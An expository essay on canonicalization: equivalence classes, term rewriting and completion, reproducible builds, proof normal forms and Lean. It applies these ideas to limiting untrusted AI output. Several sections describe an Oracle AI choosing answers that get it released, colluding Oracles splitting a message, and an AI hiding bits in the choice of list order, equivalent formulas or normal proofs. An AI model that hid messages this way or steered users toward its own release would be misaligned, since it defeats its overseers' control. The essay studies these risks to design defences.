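# Canonicalization in practice: normal forms, canonical graph labelling and reproducible builds, and their use on AI-generated artifacts

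## What canonicalization means and which choices it removes

Canonicalization means replacing any of several equivalent forms of a thing with a single form that everyone concerned has agreed on beforehand. Chemists use it to give each molecule one written name, and software distributors use a closely related method to let strangers confirm that a program came from its published source code. It may also help with the newer problem of using output from an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust.

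Fractions are a simple example. If 50 people sit in a hall with 100 seats, the share of seats they fill can be written as 2/4, 3/6, 50/100 or infinitely many other fractions. Someone who only has to be correct can choose any of them. Reducing to lowest terms removes that choice, because dividing the numerator and denominator by their greatest common divisor and keeping the denominator positive turns every correct answer into 1/2.

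### Classes, representatives and canonicalizers

An equivalence relation is the rule that settles which outputs count as the same for the purpose at hand. Write x ~ y when x and y count as the same. The rule has to meet three conditions: x ~ x always holds; if x ~ y then y ~ x; and if x ~ y and y ~ z then x ~ z. For fractions, a/b ~ c/d exactly when ad = bc. Any such rule divides the objects into equivalence classes, so that each object lies in exactly one class together with everything equivalent to it. A canonical form is the one member chosen to represent its class, and a canonicalizer is a program c that takes any object and returns the canonical form of its class. It must satisfy two conditions:

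- c(x) ~ x, so the output is still equivalent to what went in.
- If x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y), so equivalent inputs give identical outputs.

Both conditions are necessary. A program that turned every fraction into 1/2 would meet the second condition but be useless, and one that returned every fraction unchanged would meet only the first. When both hold, c(x) = c(y) implies x ~ c(x) = c(y) ~ y, so two objects are equivalent exactly when their canonical forms are identical, and equivalence can be tested by comparing two strings. *Practical Graph Isomorphism*, by the developers of the network-comparison programs nauty and Traces, justifies using canonical forms on the grounds that checking whether two objects are identical is usually far easier than checking whether they are equivalent.

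The choice of which member represents the class is a convention. According to the same guide, most graph programs choose a member that is easy for a computer to find, even if it is hard for a person to define. Such a convention can still limit an untrusted producer, as long as the producer had no part in choosing it.

The equivalence relation deserves more care, because it determines which differences people agree to ignore. If 50 of 100 patients recover in one trial and 1 of 2 in another, the recovery rates are equal, but the first trial provides much stronger evidence. Reducing 50/100 to 1/2 is fine for a reader who only wants the rate, but it discards the sample size, which is needed to judge how far to trust that rate.

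Many useful programs do not meet the second condition. A normalizer removes some differences between equivalent objects but does not guarantee a single form. For example, a program that halves the top and bottom of a fraction for as long as both are even turns 2/4 into 1/2 and 50/100 into 25/50 but leaves 3/6 unchanged, so three equal fractions end up in three different forms. Each result is a normal form, meaning an expression to which no rewrite rule applies, but checking whether the normal forms are identical does not reveal that the fractions are equal.

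A normalizer can also give two results for the same input, depending on which steps it takes. The lecture notes *Canonical Reduction Systems in Symbolic Mathematics* contain a small example. Suppose two vectors are equivalent when their difference is a combination of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the only step allowed is to subtract a multiple of one of these two vectors to clear the first entry. Starting from (1, 2, 2), subtracting the first vector gives (0, 2, 2) and subtracting the second gives (0, 1, 1). Neither result can be reduced further, although the two are equivalent. Adding a third vector, (0, 1, 1), to the rules fixes this, since both results then reduce to (0, 0, 0). Computer algebra programs have the same difficulty whenever they simplify a formula, and Buchberger and Loos (1982), in *Algebraic Simplification*, formally stated the problem of canonical simplification.

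### Canonical and deterministic

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. This is a much weaker property than canonicalization, though people often confuse the two. Suppose one program always answers the question about the hall with 50/100 and another always answers 3/6. Both are deterministic, but their answers are written differently because each author was free to choose the form. Similarly, a language model may return the same text every time for the same prompt, but that text is still one of a great many that would have served.

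Every canonicalizer, however, is deterministic in its output. Any object is equivalent to itself, so the second condition requires the same output each time. The steps may still vary between runs. For example, a program could cancel a fraction's common factors in random order and would always reach lowest terms.

People in the field use "deterministic" and "canonical" loosely. CBOR Book's *Determinism*, a chapter on a binary data format, defines deterministic encoding as encoding in which logically equivalent inputs always produce the same bytes. This is the canonical property, and the chapter notes that people often treat the two words as synonyms. The documentation of Protobuf, Google's format for packing structured data into bytes, distinguishes them. In a section headed "Deterministic is not Canonical", Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* lists schema changes, application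 changes, different build flags and library updates as things that can change the bytes while the content stays the same.

Some of the obstacles to canonical serialization listed in Protobuf's documentation are inherent. A program may receive fields that its version of the schema lacks, and it keeps them so that newer and older software can work together. Because a plain run of bytes and a nested message carry the same type marker in the byte format, the program can't tell whether to open an unknown field and put its contents in order. Other obstacles are deliberate. The developers leave the order of fields undefined to allow optimization, and they want to scramble it in some configurations so that nobody relies on it.

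That decision is reasonable for a data format but awkward for anyone who signs messages, because a signature covers exact bytes. Cosmos' *ADR 027* (2020), a design document from a blockchain project, states that one Protobuf document has a practically unlimited number of valid encodings, and proposes a fixed encoding for a subset of documents. It is common to give up part of the domain in this way to get a single form for the rest.

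### Three ways to enforce a canonical form

An agreed form restrains an untrusted producer only if somebody enforces it. The three ways to enforce it differ in who does the work and who has to be trusted.

The receiver can run a trusted canonicalizer on what the producer sends. If the producer sends 50/100, the canonicalizer turns it into 1/2, and the reader sees only 1/2. The producer doesn't have to do anything, but this works only if everyone downstream uses the canonical form and ignores the original. The canonicalizer must also be correct. If a bug makes it return different outputs for two equivalent inputs, the producer can again choose between them, and may be the first to notice the bug.

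Alternatively, a checker can reject anything that is not already canonical. For fractions, it accepts a/b only if b is positive and the greatest common divisor of a and b is 1. The producer now does the reducing, and checking can take much less computation. For example, confirming that a list is in order takes one pass, while sorting it takes more. The producer can still cause a rejection by sending something unacceptable or nothing at all. The method also requires that the checker be able to tell whether something is canonical, which is sometimes impossible. Some digital signature schemes make signing deterministic by requiring the signer to derive a secret number from the message by a fixed rule instead of drawing it at random. Cendyne notes in *Deterministic Digital Signature Algorithms* that a verifier cannot tell whether the signer did so. The rule therefore protects an honest signer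 from bad randomness but doesn't prevent a dishonest one from choosing the number some other way.

Finally, independent parties can recompute the output and compare results. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, from a project that promotes this method for software, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. The parties don't need a canonicalizer, because they only test the copies for equality. A deterministic procedure is enough, because they agreed on it before running it. Trust in the result depends on at least one of the recomputing parties being honest and independent of the producer. The remaining choices belong to whoever writes the source and fixes the instructions. Under that definition, the software's authors or distributors also specify the relevant parts of the environment, so a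 producer who is also the author still has many choices.

### Many valid answers from an untrusted AI

The AI problem goes back to earlier proposals to confine a powerful system, called an Oracle, to answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) note that even a perfectly confined Oracle affects the world through its answers. They assume the worst about its ability and suppose that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. An Oracle with the goal of being released will choose that answer.

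One of their two remedies is the low-bandwidth Oracle. The designers draw up a list of allowed answers, containing nothing that could lead to release, and the system can only pick from that list, which may be as short as yes and no. A list of N answers lets it convey log₂ N bits, so 1,024 answers allow 10 bits. For the design to be safe, the system must also optimize only its reward for the present answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several harmless ones. Two Oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer are safe only if the users can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each could deliver part of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue this from a simple decision model. The one experiment they report concerns their other design, in which the Oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads.

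A short list of possible answers works for a question like "which of these companies will do best?" but not for a request for a proof or a program, which may run to millions of bits. For those, the natural precaution is to require a certificate, which is data supplied with the answer that lets a simple program check it. A sound checker stops wrong answers but doesn't control which of the right answers the system sends. In the LessWrong post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, paulfchristiano (2010) observed that a valid proof could still contain a threat or a trick. He proposed extracting the shortest and alphabetically earliest proof the system could find, so that the system would have no influence over which proof came back. He later wrote that his scheme for doing this does not work, though the aim makes sense without it.

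A checker can leave a system many ways to give a correct answer. Suppose the task is to find, in a network of acquaintances, 20 people who all know one another. The checker looks up all 190 pairs and accepts or rejects the answer. The system can list the 20 people in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so its choice of order can carry about 61 bits to any reader who knows the code, such as another copy of the same system. Sorting the list by name removes those bits. But if the network contains 1,024 such groups, the system can still choose which one to name, and that choice can carry another 10 bits.

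Those 10 bits are the residual choice, the freedom a producer still has after canonicalization to choose which class of equivalent outputs to supply. Canonicalization removes only the choice within a class. In the terms of the low-bandwidth Oracle, it shortens the effective list of answers from every acceptable string to every acceptable class. The number of acceptable classes depends on the problem. There is only one for the share of seats in the hall, but there may be too many to count for "write a program that does this".

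The equivalence relation is a matter of choice. Declaring all 1,024 groups equivalent and accepting only the first in alphabetical order would leave the system nothing to decide except whether to reply, but this rule would be hard to enforce. The checker would have to establish that no earlier group exists, which is much harder than checking that 20 given people know one another.

Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, studied exactly this situation. A checker with limited computing time exchanges messages with an untrusted prover of unlimited power. For each input x there must be one canonical solution s(x). An honest prover can get the checker to output s(x) with probability at least 2/3, and against any dishonest prover the checker outputs either s(x) or a rejection with probability at least 2/3. The results differ sharply by problem:

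- For graph isomorphism, the task of matching up the points of two networks so that their connections agree, a constant number of rounds is enough, although many matchings may exist. The canonical solution is the alphabetically first matching. The prover establishes that it is first by showing that a series of specially constructed pairs of networks do not match.
- For NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, a constant number of rounds is very unlikely to suffice. If it did for even one of them, the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of ever harder classes of problem, would collapse to its third level, and most theorists expect that it does not. Finding a large group of mutual acquaintances is a problem of this kind.
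- If the number of rounds may grow with the size of the problem, a sufficiently powerful prover can show that a solution to any problem with quickly checkable solutions is the alphabetically first one.

These theorems concern worst cases, and a particular network may be easy. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols for some problems solvable in polynomial time. The prover also runs in polynomial time, and the checker confirms that a solution is canonical with far less work than the best known algorithm needs to find one. How much choice can be removed therefore varies. A fine equivalence relation, such as "same people, different order", takes little computation to enforce but leaves many choices open, while a coarse one leaves few but may be infeasible to enforce.

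The choice left after canonicalization matters even when it amounts to very few bits. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, an Oracle predicts which stock will rise, and investors who hear the prediction bid up the price, so the Oracle helps cause the rise it predicted. Giving every company one canonical name would not help, because the Oracle would still choose between companies, which are in different equivalence classes. They suggest asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

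## Term rewriting: reducing expressions to a single normal form

Reducing a fraction to lowest terms relies on the greatest common divisor, so the method works only for fractions. Term rewriting is a more general way to build canonicalizers for formulas. It turns each equation that determines which formulas count as equal into a one-way replacement rule, then applies the rules until none fits. Whether the normal form is also a canonical form depends on two properties of the rules.

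*Rewrite Systems* (Dershowitz and Jouannaud, 1990) introduces the subject with a game played on a row of black and white beans. The player may remove the white bean from any adjacent pair of different colours, or replace two adjacent black beans with one white bean. Every move leaves one bean fewer, so the game must end, but the result can depend on which moves the player chooses. Starting from white-black-black, removing the white bean leaves two black beans, which can then be replaced with one white bean. Replacing the black beans first leaves two white beans and no legal move. If the game also allows two adjacent white beans to become one, every game ends with a single bean, and its colour depends only on the starting row.

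### Termination and confluence

A term is an expression built from variables, constants and function symbols, such as (x·y)·1. A rewrite rule l → r permits replacing any part of a term that has the shape of l with the corresponding r. Klop (1987), in *Term rewriting systems*, requires that the left side not be a lone variable, which would match everything, and that every variable on the right also occur on the left. For example, if S(n) stands for the number after n, the rules x + 0 → x and x + S(y) → S(x + y) are enough to do addition. They turn S(S(0)) + S(0), which is 2 + 1, into S(S(S(0)) + 0) and then into S(S(S(0))), which is 3.

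Three properties matter for a set of rules:

- It is terminating if no sequence of steps goes on forever.
- It is confluent if, whenever a term can reach both p and q in any number of steps, p and q can both reach some common term.
- It is locally confluent if the same holds whenever p and q are each one step away from the starting term.

Termination gives every term at least one normal form, and confluence gives it at most one, because two different normal forms cannot be rewritten any further to reach a common term. A system with both properties is called complete, and rewriting with it is a canonicalizer in the sense of the previous section. Here, x ~ y when a chain of rewrite steps, some taken forwards and some backwards, connects x to y. In *ISR 2026 — Basic Track*, a set of summer-school slides, Endrullis, Kop and van Raamsdonk (2026) prove that equivalent terms have the same normal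 form by removing the chain's peaks, which are terms that rewrite towards both ends of the chain. Confluence lets them replace each peak with a valley, a term that both sides rewrite to. When no peaks remain, x and y rewrite to a common term, so they have the same normal form.

### Newman's lemma

Confluence is hard to check directly because the diverging sequences can be of any length. Local confluence only concerns diverging sequences of one step each. By Newman's lemma (1942), a terminating and locally confluent system is confluent.

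The short proof, which Klop credits to Gérard Huet, goes roughly as follows. Call a term good if any two terms it can reach can themselves reach a common term. Suppose every term one step away from x is good, and x reaches both p and q. If p or q is x itself, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the two routes begin with steps to some p₁ and q₁. By local confluence, p₁ and q₁ both reach some u. Since p₁ is good and reaches both p and u, these two reach a common v. Now q₁ reaches both v and q, and q₁ is good, so v and q reach a common w. Since p reaches w through v, x is good. So any term that is not good has another such term one step away, and repeating this gives an infinite sequence of steps, which termination rules out.

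Newman's lemma fails without termination. Take four objects and the rules a → b, b → a, a → c and b → d. From a, one step leads to b or c, and these meet at c, because b can go back to a and then on to c. From b, one step leads to a or d, and these meet at d in the same way. The system is therefore locally confluent. But a can reach both c and d, and no rule applies to either, so the system is not confluent. A producer who controls the order of the steps could choose which of the two to deliver, which gives them one bit of choice.

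The web tutorial *Confluence and the Knuth-Bendix completion* describes confluence and local confluence as equivalent without mentioning the termination condition. The equivalence still holds for the tutorial's systems, which always terminate because each rule replaces a word with one that comes earlier in a fixed order.

### Critical pairs and completion

Local confluence concerns infinitely many terms, but the results of two steps from the same term can fail to meet only if the fixed patterns of the two rules overlap. If the steps act on separate parts, they can be done in either order. If one acts inside a part that the other rule matched with a variable, the results also meet, although the inner step may need repeating for each copy. To find every overlap, one fits the left side of one rule onto part of the left side of another (or of the same rule) in the most general way possible. The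 two results of rewriting the overlapping term form a critical pair. As Klop reports, Huet proved that a system is locally confluent exactly when both members of every critical pair can reach a common term. A terminating system with finitely many rules has finitely many critical pairs, so a finite check settles whether it is confluent.

In 1970 Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix turned this check into a method of repair:

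1. Choose an ordering on terms that has no infinite descending chains and that still holds when terms are placed inside larger ones or their variables are filled in.
2. Turn each equation into a rule that leads from the greater side to the smaller. If neither side is greater, the procedure fails.
3. Compute the critical pairs and reduce both members of each pair as far as possible.
4. If the reduced members differ, treat them as a new equation, turn it into a rule, and delete any rules that have become redundant.
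5. Stop when every critical pair meets.

Every new rule follows from the original equations, so the procedure never changes which terms are equal. The extra rule in the bean game is a repair of this type, because white-black-black is an overlap that reduces to either one white bean or two, depending on the order of reduction.

Klop completes the axioms of a group by hand. A group is a collection with a product, a neutral element 1 and an inverse x⁻¹ for every element x, such as the moves of a Rubik's cube. Three equations define it, here already turned into rules:

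- 1·x → x
- x⁻¹·x → 1
- (x·y)·z → x·(y·z)

These rules are too weak as they stand. For example, a·1 equals a in every group, but no rule applies to it. Completion finds the missing rules from overlaps. The second and third rules both apply to (x⁻¹·x)·z. One gives 1·z and then z, and the other gives x⁻¹·(x·z), which cannot be reduced further. The two must be equal, so x⁻¹·(x·z) → z becomes a rule. The rest follow in the same way:

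| Overlapping term | One result | Other result | New rule | Kept at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x⁻¹·x)·z | z | x⁻¹·(x·z) | x⁻¹·(x·z) → z | yes |
| (y⁻¹)⁻¹·(y⁻¹·y) | y | (y⁻¹)⁻¹·1 | (y⁻¹)⁻¹·1 → y | no |
| 1⁻¹·(1·z) | z | 1⁻¹·z | 1⁻¹·z → z | no |
| ((y⁻¹)⁻¹·1)·x | y·x | (y⁻¹)⁻¹·x | (y⁻¹)⁻¹·x → y·x | no |
| (y⁻¹)⁻¹·1 | y | y·1 | y·1 → y | yes |
| (y⁻¹)⁻¹·1 | y | (y⁻¹)⁻¹ | (y⁻¹)⁻¹ → y | yes |
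| 1⁻¹·1 | 1 | 1⁻¹ | 1⁻¹ → 1 | yes |
| (y⁻¹)⁻¹·y⁻¹ | 1 | y·y⁻¹ | y·y⁻¹ → 1 | yes |
| (y·y⁻¹)·x | x | y·(y⁻¹·x) | y·(y⁻¹·x) → x | yes |
| (x·y)·(x·y)⁻¹ | 1 | x·(y·(x·y)⁻¹) | x·(y·(x·y)⁻¹) → 1 | no |
| x⁻¹·(x·(y·(x·y)⁻¹)) | x⁻¹ | y·(x·y)⁻¹ | y·(x·y)⁻¹ → x⁻¹ | no |
| y⁻¹·(y·(x·y)⁻¹) | y⁻¹·x⁻¹ | (x·y)⁻¹ | (x·y)⁻¹ → y⁻¹·x⁻¹ | yes |

Later rules make five of the twelve redundant. The seven that remain, together with the original three, form a complete system of ten rules.

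Klop warns that reversing the last rule leads to disastrous complications, although the reversed rule looks more natural because it shortens terms. The ordering he recommends, a version of the recursive path ordering, ranks symbols instead of counting them. If inverse ranks above product, a term with an inverse on the outside is greater than a product whenever it is greater than each factor. So (x·y)⁻¹ is greater than y⁻¹·x⁻¹ even though it is shorter.

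With the ten rules, the order of steps no longer affects the result. Here are two ways to reduce ((a·b)⁻¹·a)·b:

| Regroup first | Expand the inverse first |
|---|---|
| ((a·b)⁻¹·a)·b | ((a·b)⁻¹·a)·b |
| (a·b)⁻¹·(a·b) | ((b⁻¹·a⁻¹)·a)·b |
| 1 | (b⁻¹·(a⁻¹·a))·b |
| | (b⁻¹·1)·b |
| | b⁻¹·b |
| | 1 |

Normal forms can also show that two formulas are not equal. Since a·b and b·a are different normal forms, they cannot be equal in every group. Winkler (2021), in *Term Rewriting*, gives an example using an invented puzzle about gene editing. Engineers can make five kinds of reversible substitution in a DNA string and want to know whether a harmful virus could ever result. Failing to produce it in experiments would not prove that it is impossible. A completion program treats the five substitutions as equations and turns them into six rules. These reduce the starting string to T and the harmful one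 to TGT, so no series of substitutions leads from one to the other.

### Where the method fails

Commutativity, x + y = y + x, is the simplest obstacle. The rule x + y → y + x applies to its own result, so it rewrites a + b to b + a and back forever without reaching a normal form. No ordering of the kind completion needs can orient the equation, because one that placed x + y above y + x for all x and y would also have to place y + x above x + y. One solution is to keep the equation and apply it to a particular expression only when the result comes earlier in a fixed order, which in effect sorts the sum. Another is to build commutativity and associativity into the matching, so that a sum is treated as an unordered collection. Winkler uses the second method for a puzzle about 20 red, 18 blue and 16 green chameleons, in which any two of different colours that meet both change to the third colour.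 The colony reduces to 52 animals of one colour and 2 of another, while the three single-colour colonies of 54 all reduce to 54 animals of one particular colour. These normal forms differ, so the chameleons can never all become the same colour.

Completion can also run forever, and the choice of ordering can decide whether it does. One example uses words in the letters a, A and b, where A is the inverse of a, and b commutes with a. The ordering compares words by length and then alphabetically. If the alphabet is ordered a, A, b, four rules are enough: aA and Aa reduce to the empty word, ba → ab, and bA → Ab. If it is ordered a, b, A, the last rule becomes Ab → bA, and abA can no longer be reduced although it equals b. Adding the rule abA → b leaves the same problem with abbA, then with abbbA, and so on without end.

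Some theories have no finite complete rule set under any ordering. Such a set would let anyone decide whether two terms are equal by normalizing both and comparing the results. Deciding this equality is called the word problem, and for some theories no algorithm can do it. Klop's example is combinatory logic, a notation for computable functions with only three equations: Sxyz = xz(yz), Kxy = x and Ix = x. Any computer program can be written in this notation, so a general test for equality would decide questions about programs that are known to be undecidable. In 1947, Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently found finite sets of equations between words for which the word problem is undecidable, and Pyotr Novikov did the same for groups in 1955. The ten group rules are not affected because they decide only which equations hold in every group, but adding equations about particular elements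 can make the word problem undecidable. This limit applies to every method, because any canonicalizer that always finishes would solve the word problem.

A solvable word problem also does not guarantee a finite complete system. Klop cites a theorem of Kapur and Narendran that the equation aba = bab over the letters a and b has no such system, although equality under it is easy to decide. He also gives the example of unordered collections of whole numbers, where the only equation lets two insertions be swapped. A program can put such a collection into canonical form by sorting it, but no finite complete system in the same notation can do this.

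### Simplifiers, compilers and e-graphs

Most software that rewrites expressions does not try to be complete. In the proof assistant Lean, in which people and AI systems write machine-checked mathematics, the simp command rewrites with thousands of equations that library authors have marked for it. Each use produces a proof that Lean's small trusted core checks, so the result is equal to the input. But two equal inputs may give different results, because the rules as a whole need not be confluent. An author can also add a pair of rules that loops, in which case simp gives up after a set number of steps. To keep commutativity from looping, simp applies it only when that moves the expression down a fixed order. The result also depends on which library files are loaded, so the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, discourage using an unrestricted simp in the middle of a proof,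 where a new rule elsewhere could change the expression that the next line relies on.

The related command ring_nf handles a narrower domain, expressions built with addition and multiplication for which the usual laws of arithmetic hold. These expressions do have a canonical form, which is found by multiplying everything out, collecting like terms and sorting them. The companion command ring proves equations by normalizing both sides together in this way. However, Mathlib's implementation has numbered the unknowns in the order they appear, so x + y and y + x may come out differently when normalized in separate calls. Comparing answers from different sources would therefore require fixing the order of the unknowns in advance.

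Compilers have passes that their developers call canonicalization, but in the terminology used here these are normalizers. In LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and Rust, the InstCombine pass moves constants to the right of an addition, writes multiplication by a power of two as a bit shift, and turns comparisons into tests of equality where it can, so later passes have to recognize fewer patterns. In 2023 LLVM's developers made the pass run once by default instead of repeating until nothing changed, because the repeats took time and rarely found anything. MLIR, a related framework used in many machine-learning compilers, has a canonicalization pass that its developers describe as best-effort. It applies patterns greedily, up to a limit on the number of rounds, so that a faulty pair of patterns cannot loop forever. These are sensible choices for a compiler, which must be fast and correct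 but works nearly as well when two equivalent programs end up looking different.

When a program rewrites in place, an early step can also block a better one. A program that turns (a × 2)/2 into (a shifted left by one)/2 has made the multiplication faster but can no longer cancel the twos. E-graphs avoid this by keeping both forms. An e-graph groups equal expressions into classes, and each operation points to classes instead of particular expressions. Applying a rule adds the new form to the class and deletes nothing. When no rule adds anything new, or when time runs out, the program extracts the expression that minimizes a chosen measure, such as the number of operations. Max Willsey and colleagues published egg, a widely used e-graph library, in 2021, and the Cranelift code generator uses a restricted kind of e-graph. The grind command, which Lean's developers introduced in 2025, similarly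 keeps classes of equal terms, but it uses them to prove statements and does not return a preferred form.

Sharing makes e-graphs compact. There are about 17.6 billion ways to order and bracket a sum of ten different numbers, and an e-graph can hold all of them in 1,023 classes with about 57,000 operations. But the number of classes doubles with each additional number, so users normally set limits. Extraction yields a canonical form if the rules run in both directions, the process finishes, and a fixed order breaks ties in cost, because equal inputs then lead to the same set of candidates. If the process stops early, the result depends on how the input was written.

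### Which AI answers can be normalized this way

The method suits answers that are formulas in a theory with a complete rule set, such as polynomials with rational coefficients, logical formulas with and, or and not, or expressions that must be equal in every group. If someone asks an AI system to simplify ((a·b)⁻¹·a)·b, the answer 1 is correct, but so is a·a⁻¹, and so is any longer product of such cancelling pairs. The system could hide ten bits in a correct answer by writing a product of ten pairs and choosing a·a⁻¹ or b·b⁻¹ for each. If the receiver applies the ten rewrite rules for groups and keeps only the result, every such answer becomes 1, and the system can choose only whether to answer.

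The receiver has to trust the rules and the program that applies them, but neither has to come from the author of the answer. Proofs about the rules can be checked by machine. Winkler describes CeTA, a checker generated from a formal proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which accepts or rejects the certificates that termination and confluence tools produce. In the results she collected, mostly from 2019, one tool proved that 829 rewrite systems terminate, and CeTA confirmed 750 of those proofs. CeTA also confirmed 28 of 42 positive results from a confluence tool. An untrusted system could therefore supply a rule set along with a certificate, but it would then be choosing the normal forms too. For rules on words, *Confluence and the Knuth-Bendix completion* points to a remedy. The smallest complete rule set is unique once the ordering is fixed, so if the receiver chooses the ordering,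 the system cannot influence the rules.

Even within these theories, the receiver needs a limit on computation. The product (x₁ + y₁)·(x₂ + y₂)·…·(x₃₀ + y₃₀) fits on one line but has over a billion terms when multiplied out, so a hostile author could overwhelm a receiver with a short answer. The question should also fix the names of the unknowns, since otherwise the author can use them to carry a message. A question with many unequal answers, such as "find a polynomial that passes through these points", still leaves the author a choice among them.

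Many ordinary mathematical answers fall outside these theories. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an expression built from rational numbers, π, ln 2, a variable, sine, the exponential function and absolute value is always zero, so no algorithm can put all such expressions into canonical form. The same limit applies to programs. A simplifier still removes some variation, but an untrusted author with a copy of it can test candidate answers in advance and send whichever surviving form suits its purpose.

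## Normal forms of proofs, and proofs written by AI

Rewriting works on proofs as well as on formulas. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced natural deduction, a system in which each logical connective has rules for proving statements that contain it and rules for using them. To prove A → B ("if A, then B"), one assumes A and derives B. To use A → B, one combines it with a proof of A and concludes B. A proof that establishes A → B this way and immediately uses it contains a detour. To remove the detour, one takes the derivation of B and replaces each use of the assumption A with the proof of A. A proof with no detours is in normal form.

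These steps are also steps of computation. Alonzo Church designed the typed lambda calculus, a small programming language, for a purpose unrelated to natural deduction, but thirty years later the two turned out to be essentially identical (Wadler, 2014). A proof of A → B is a program that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The program that takes h and returns q is written λh.q, and a detour is (λh.q) p, that program applied to p. Removing the detour means running the program, which replaces every h in q with p. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a small example. Given a ≤ b and b ≤ c, one can first prove the claim a ≤ c and then conclude a ≤ c + 1. The normal form drops the separate claim and puts the argument for it inside the last step.

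Whether the normal form is unique depends on the logic. Intuitionistic logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so a proof of "P or Q" must prove P or prove Q. Dag Prawitz showed in 1965 that every proof in intuitionistic natural deduction has a normal form, and later work showed that the rewriting is terminating and confluent. Each proof therefore has exactly one normal form, whichever detour one removes first.

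Classical logic, which most mathematicians use, does not have this property. Gentzen's other system, the sequent calculus, has a rule called cut for proving a lemma and then using it, and he proved that every cut can be eliminated. But in classical logic the order of elimination can change the result. *On the semantics of proofs in classical sequent calculus* (2023) discusses a well-known example by Yves Lafont, which joins two unrelated proofs of the same statement, P and Q, with a cut on a lemma that neither needs. One can then eliminate the cut by deleting either P or Q. So if proofs count as the same whenever rewriting connects them, all proofs of a statement must count as the same.

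Baaz and Hetzl (2011), in *On the Non-Confluence of Cut-Elimination*, constructed a sequence of fairly short classical proofs in which the number of different cut-free forms per proof grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In some cases, the different forms agree under a coarser equivalence relation. Hetzl and Strassburger (2013), in *Herbrand-Confluence*, compared only the witnesses, the particular objects that a proof supplies for claims that something exists. They showed that, for one natural class of proofs, all normal forms of a reduction that never erases anything give the same witnesses.

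### What a unique normal form leaves open

Even in intuitionistic logic, where each proof has a unique normal form, a statement can have several normal proofs. The statement A → (A → A) has two. Both assume A twice and conclude A, but λx.λy.x takes the conclusion from the first assumption and λx.λy.y takes it from the second. Neither contains a detour, so no rewriting step turns one into the other. Prawitz conjectured that two derivations represent the same proof exactly when they reduce to the same normal form. *Generality of Proofs and its Brauerian Representation* applies this criterion to a similar case, the two ways of concluding p from "p and p", and counts them as different proofs.

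The statement (A → A) → (A → A) has infinitely many. Its proofs assume a step f that leads from A to A, and a starting point x. They can then apply f any number of times:

- λf.λx.x uses f zero times.
- λf.λx.f x uses it once.
- λf.λx.f (f x) uses it twice, and so on.

The shorter proof λf.f is also in normal form, but the usual convention identifies it with the second on the list. This statement has one normal proof for each whole number, so an author who must send a normal proof can still send any number. Any computer file can be read as a number, so in principle the proof can carry any message. This is inefficient, because a 100-bit message could need about 10³⁰ steps. If the assumptions also include a second step g from A to A, the author can choose f or g each time, sending one bit per step.

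### What it costs to remove lemmas

Removing a lemma that a proof uses only once doesn't make the proof longer, but a lemma used many times has to be copied out at each use, and the copies multiply when lemmas build on one another. Suppose a property holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. Using this rule twice gives a lemma that leads from n to n + 2, and using that lemma twice gives one that leads from n to n + 4. Ten lemmas built this way lead from n to n + 1,024 with 20 applications, while a proof without lemmas has to apply the original rule 1,024 times.

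Lemmas that contain quantifiers ("for every x") shorten proofs far more. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed in 1979 that removing lemmas can lengthen a proof beyond any fixed tower of exponentials. Hetzl (2015) sketches a later argument by Pavel Pudlák, which starts from a property that holds of 0 and the rule "if it holds of x, it holds of x + 1". The task is to prove that the property holds of a tower of n 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). For n from 1 to 4 this number is 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and for n = 5 it has 19,729 digits. With lemmas, the length of the proof is polynomial in n. Without them, the proof must use the rule at least as many times as the tower number. The height of the tower depends on how deeply the formulas in the original proof are nested, and Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, constructed cases where the height matches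 that depth up to a constant.

Aryal looked for such growth in real Lean proofs, mostly in Mathlib. A few Mathlib proofs contain hundreds of nested claims and would become between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer without them. But in every collection Aryal measured, the author's claims could halve the length of at most 2.3% of proofs, and 74% of the claims inside Mathlib's proofs are used only once. Aryal counted each use of a library theorem as a single step, so these figures exclude the length that expanding the library itself would add.

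### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user usually writes tactics, commands that construct a proof step by step. Lean turns them into a proof term, the program that corresponds to the proof. Lean's trusted core, the kernel, then checks that the term proves the statement. The kernel does not receive the tactics, so a faulty tactic or nonsense written by an AI system should at worst lead the kernel to reject the proof.

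Lean's logic also includes proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. If A is a proposition, the two proofs of A → (A → A) are therefore equal in Lean. If A is a type of data, such as the whole numbers, the same two terms are functions, one returning its first input and the other its second, and Lean treats them as different. Proof irrelevance puts all proofs of a statement in one equivalence class, but Lean does not replace them with a single representative, so anyone who opens the file still sees the proof that the author chose. Full normalization can't be relied on to produce a representative either, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand showed in 2020 that rewriting can run forever in a logic with the relevant features of Lean's.

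There is now more AI-written Lean than people can read. OpenAI's public mathematics library has 524 projects and 26 million lines, according to Aryal. Asher and Pellegrino (2026) found in *Lean Census* that Tau Ceti, another AI-written library, has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code, while the human supervisors set objectives and audited the main theorem and every definition it relied on.

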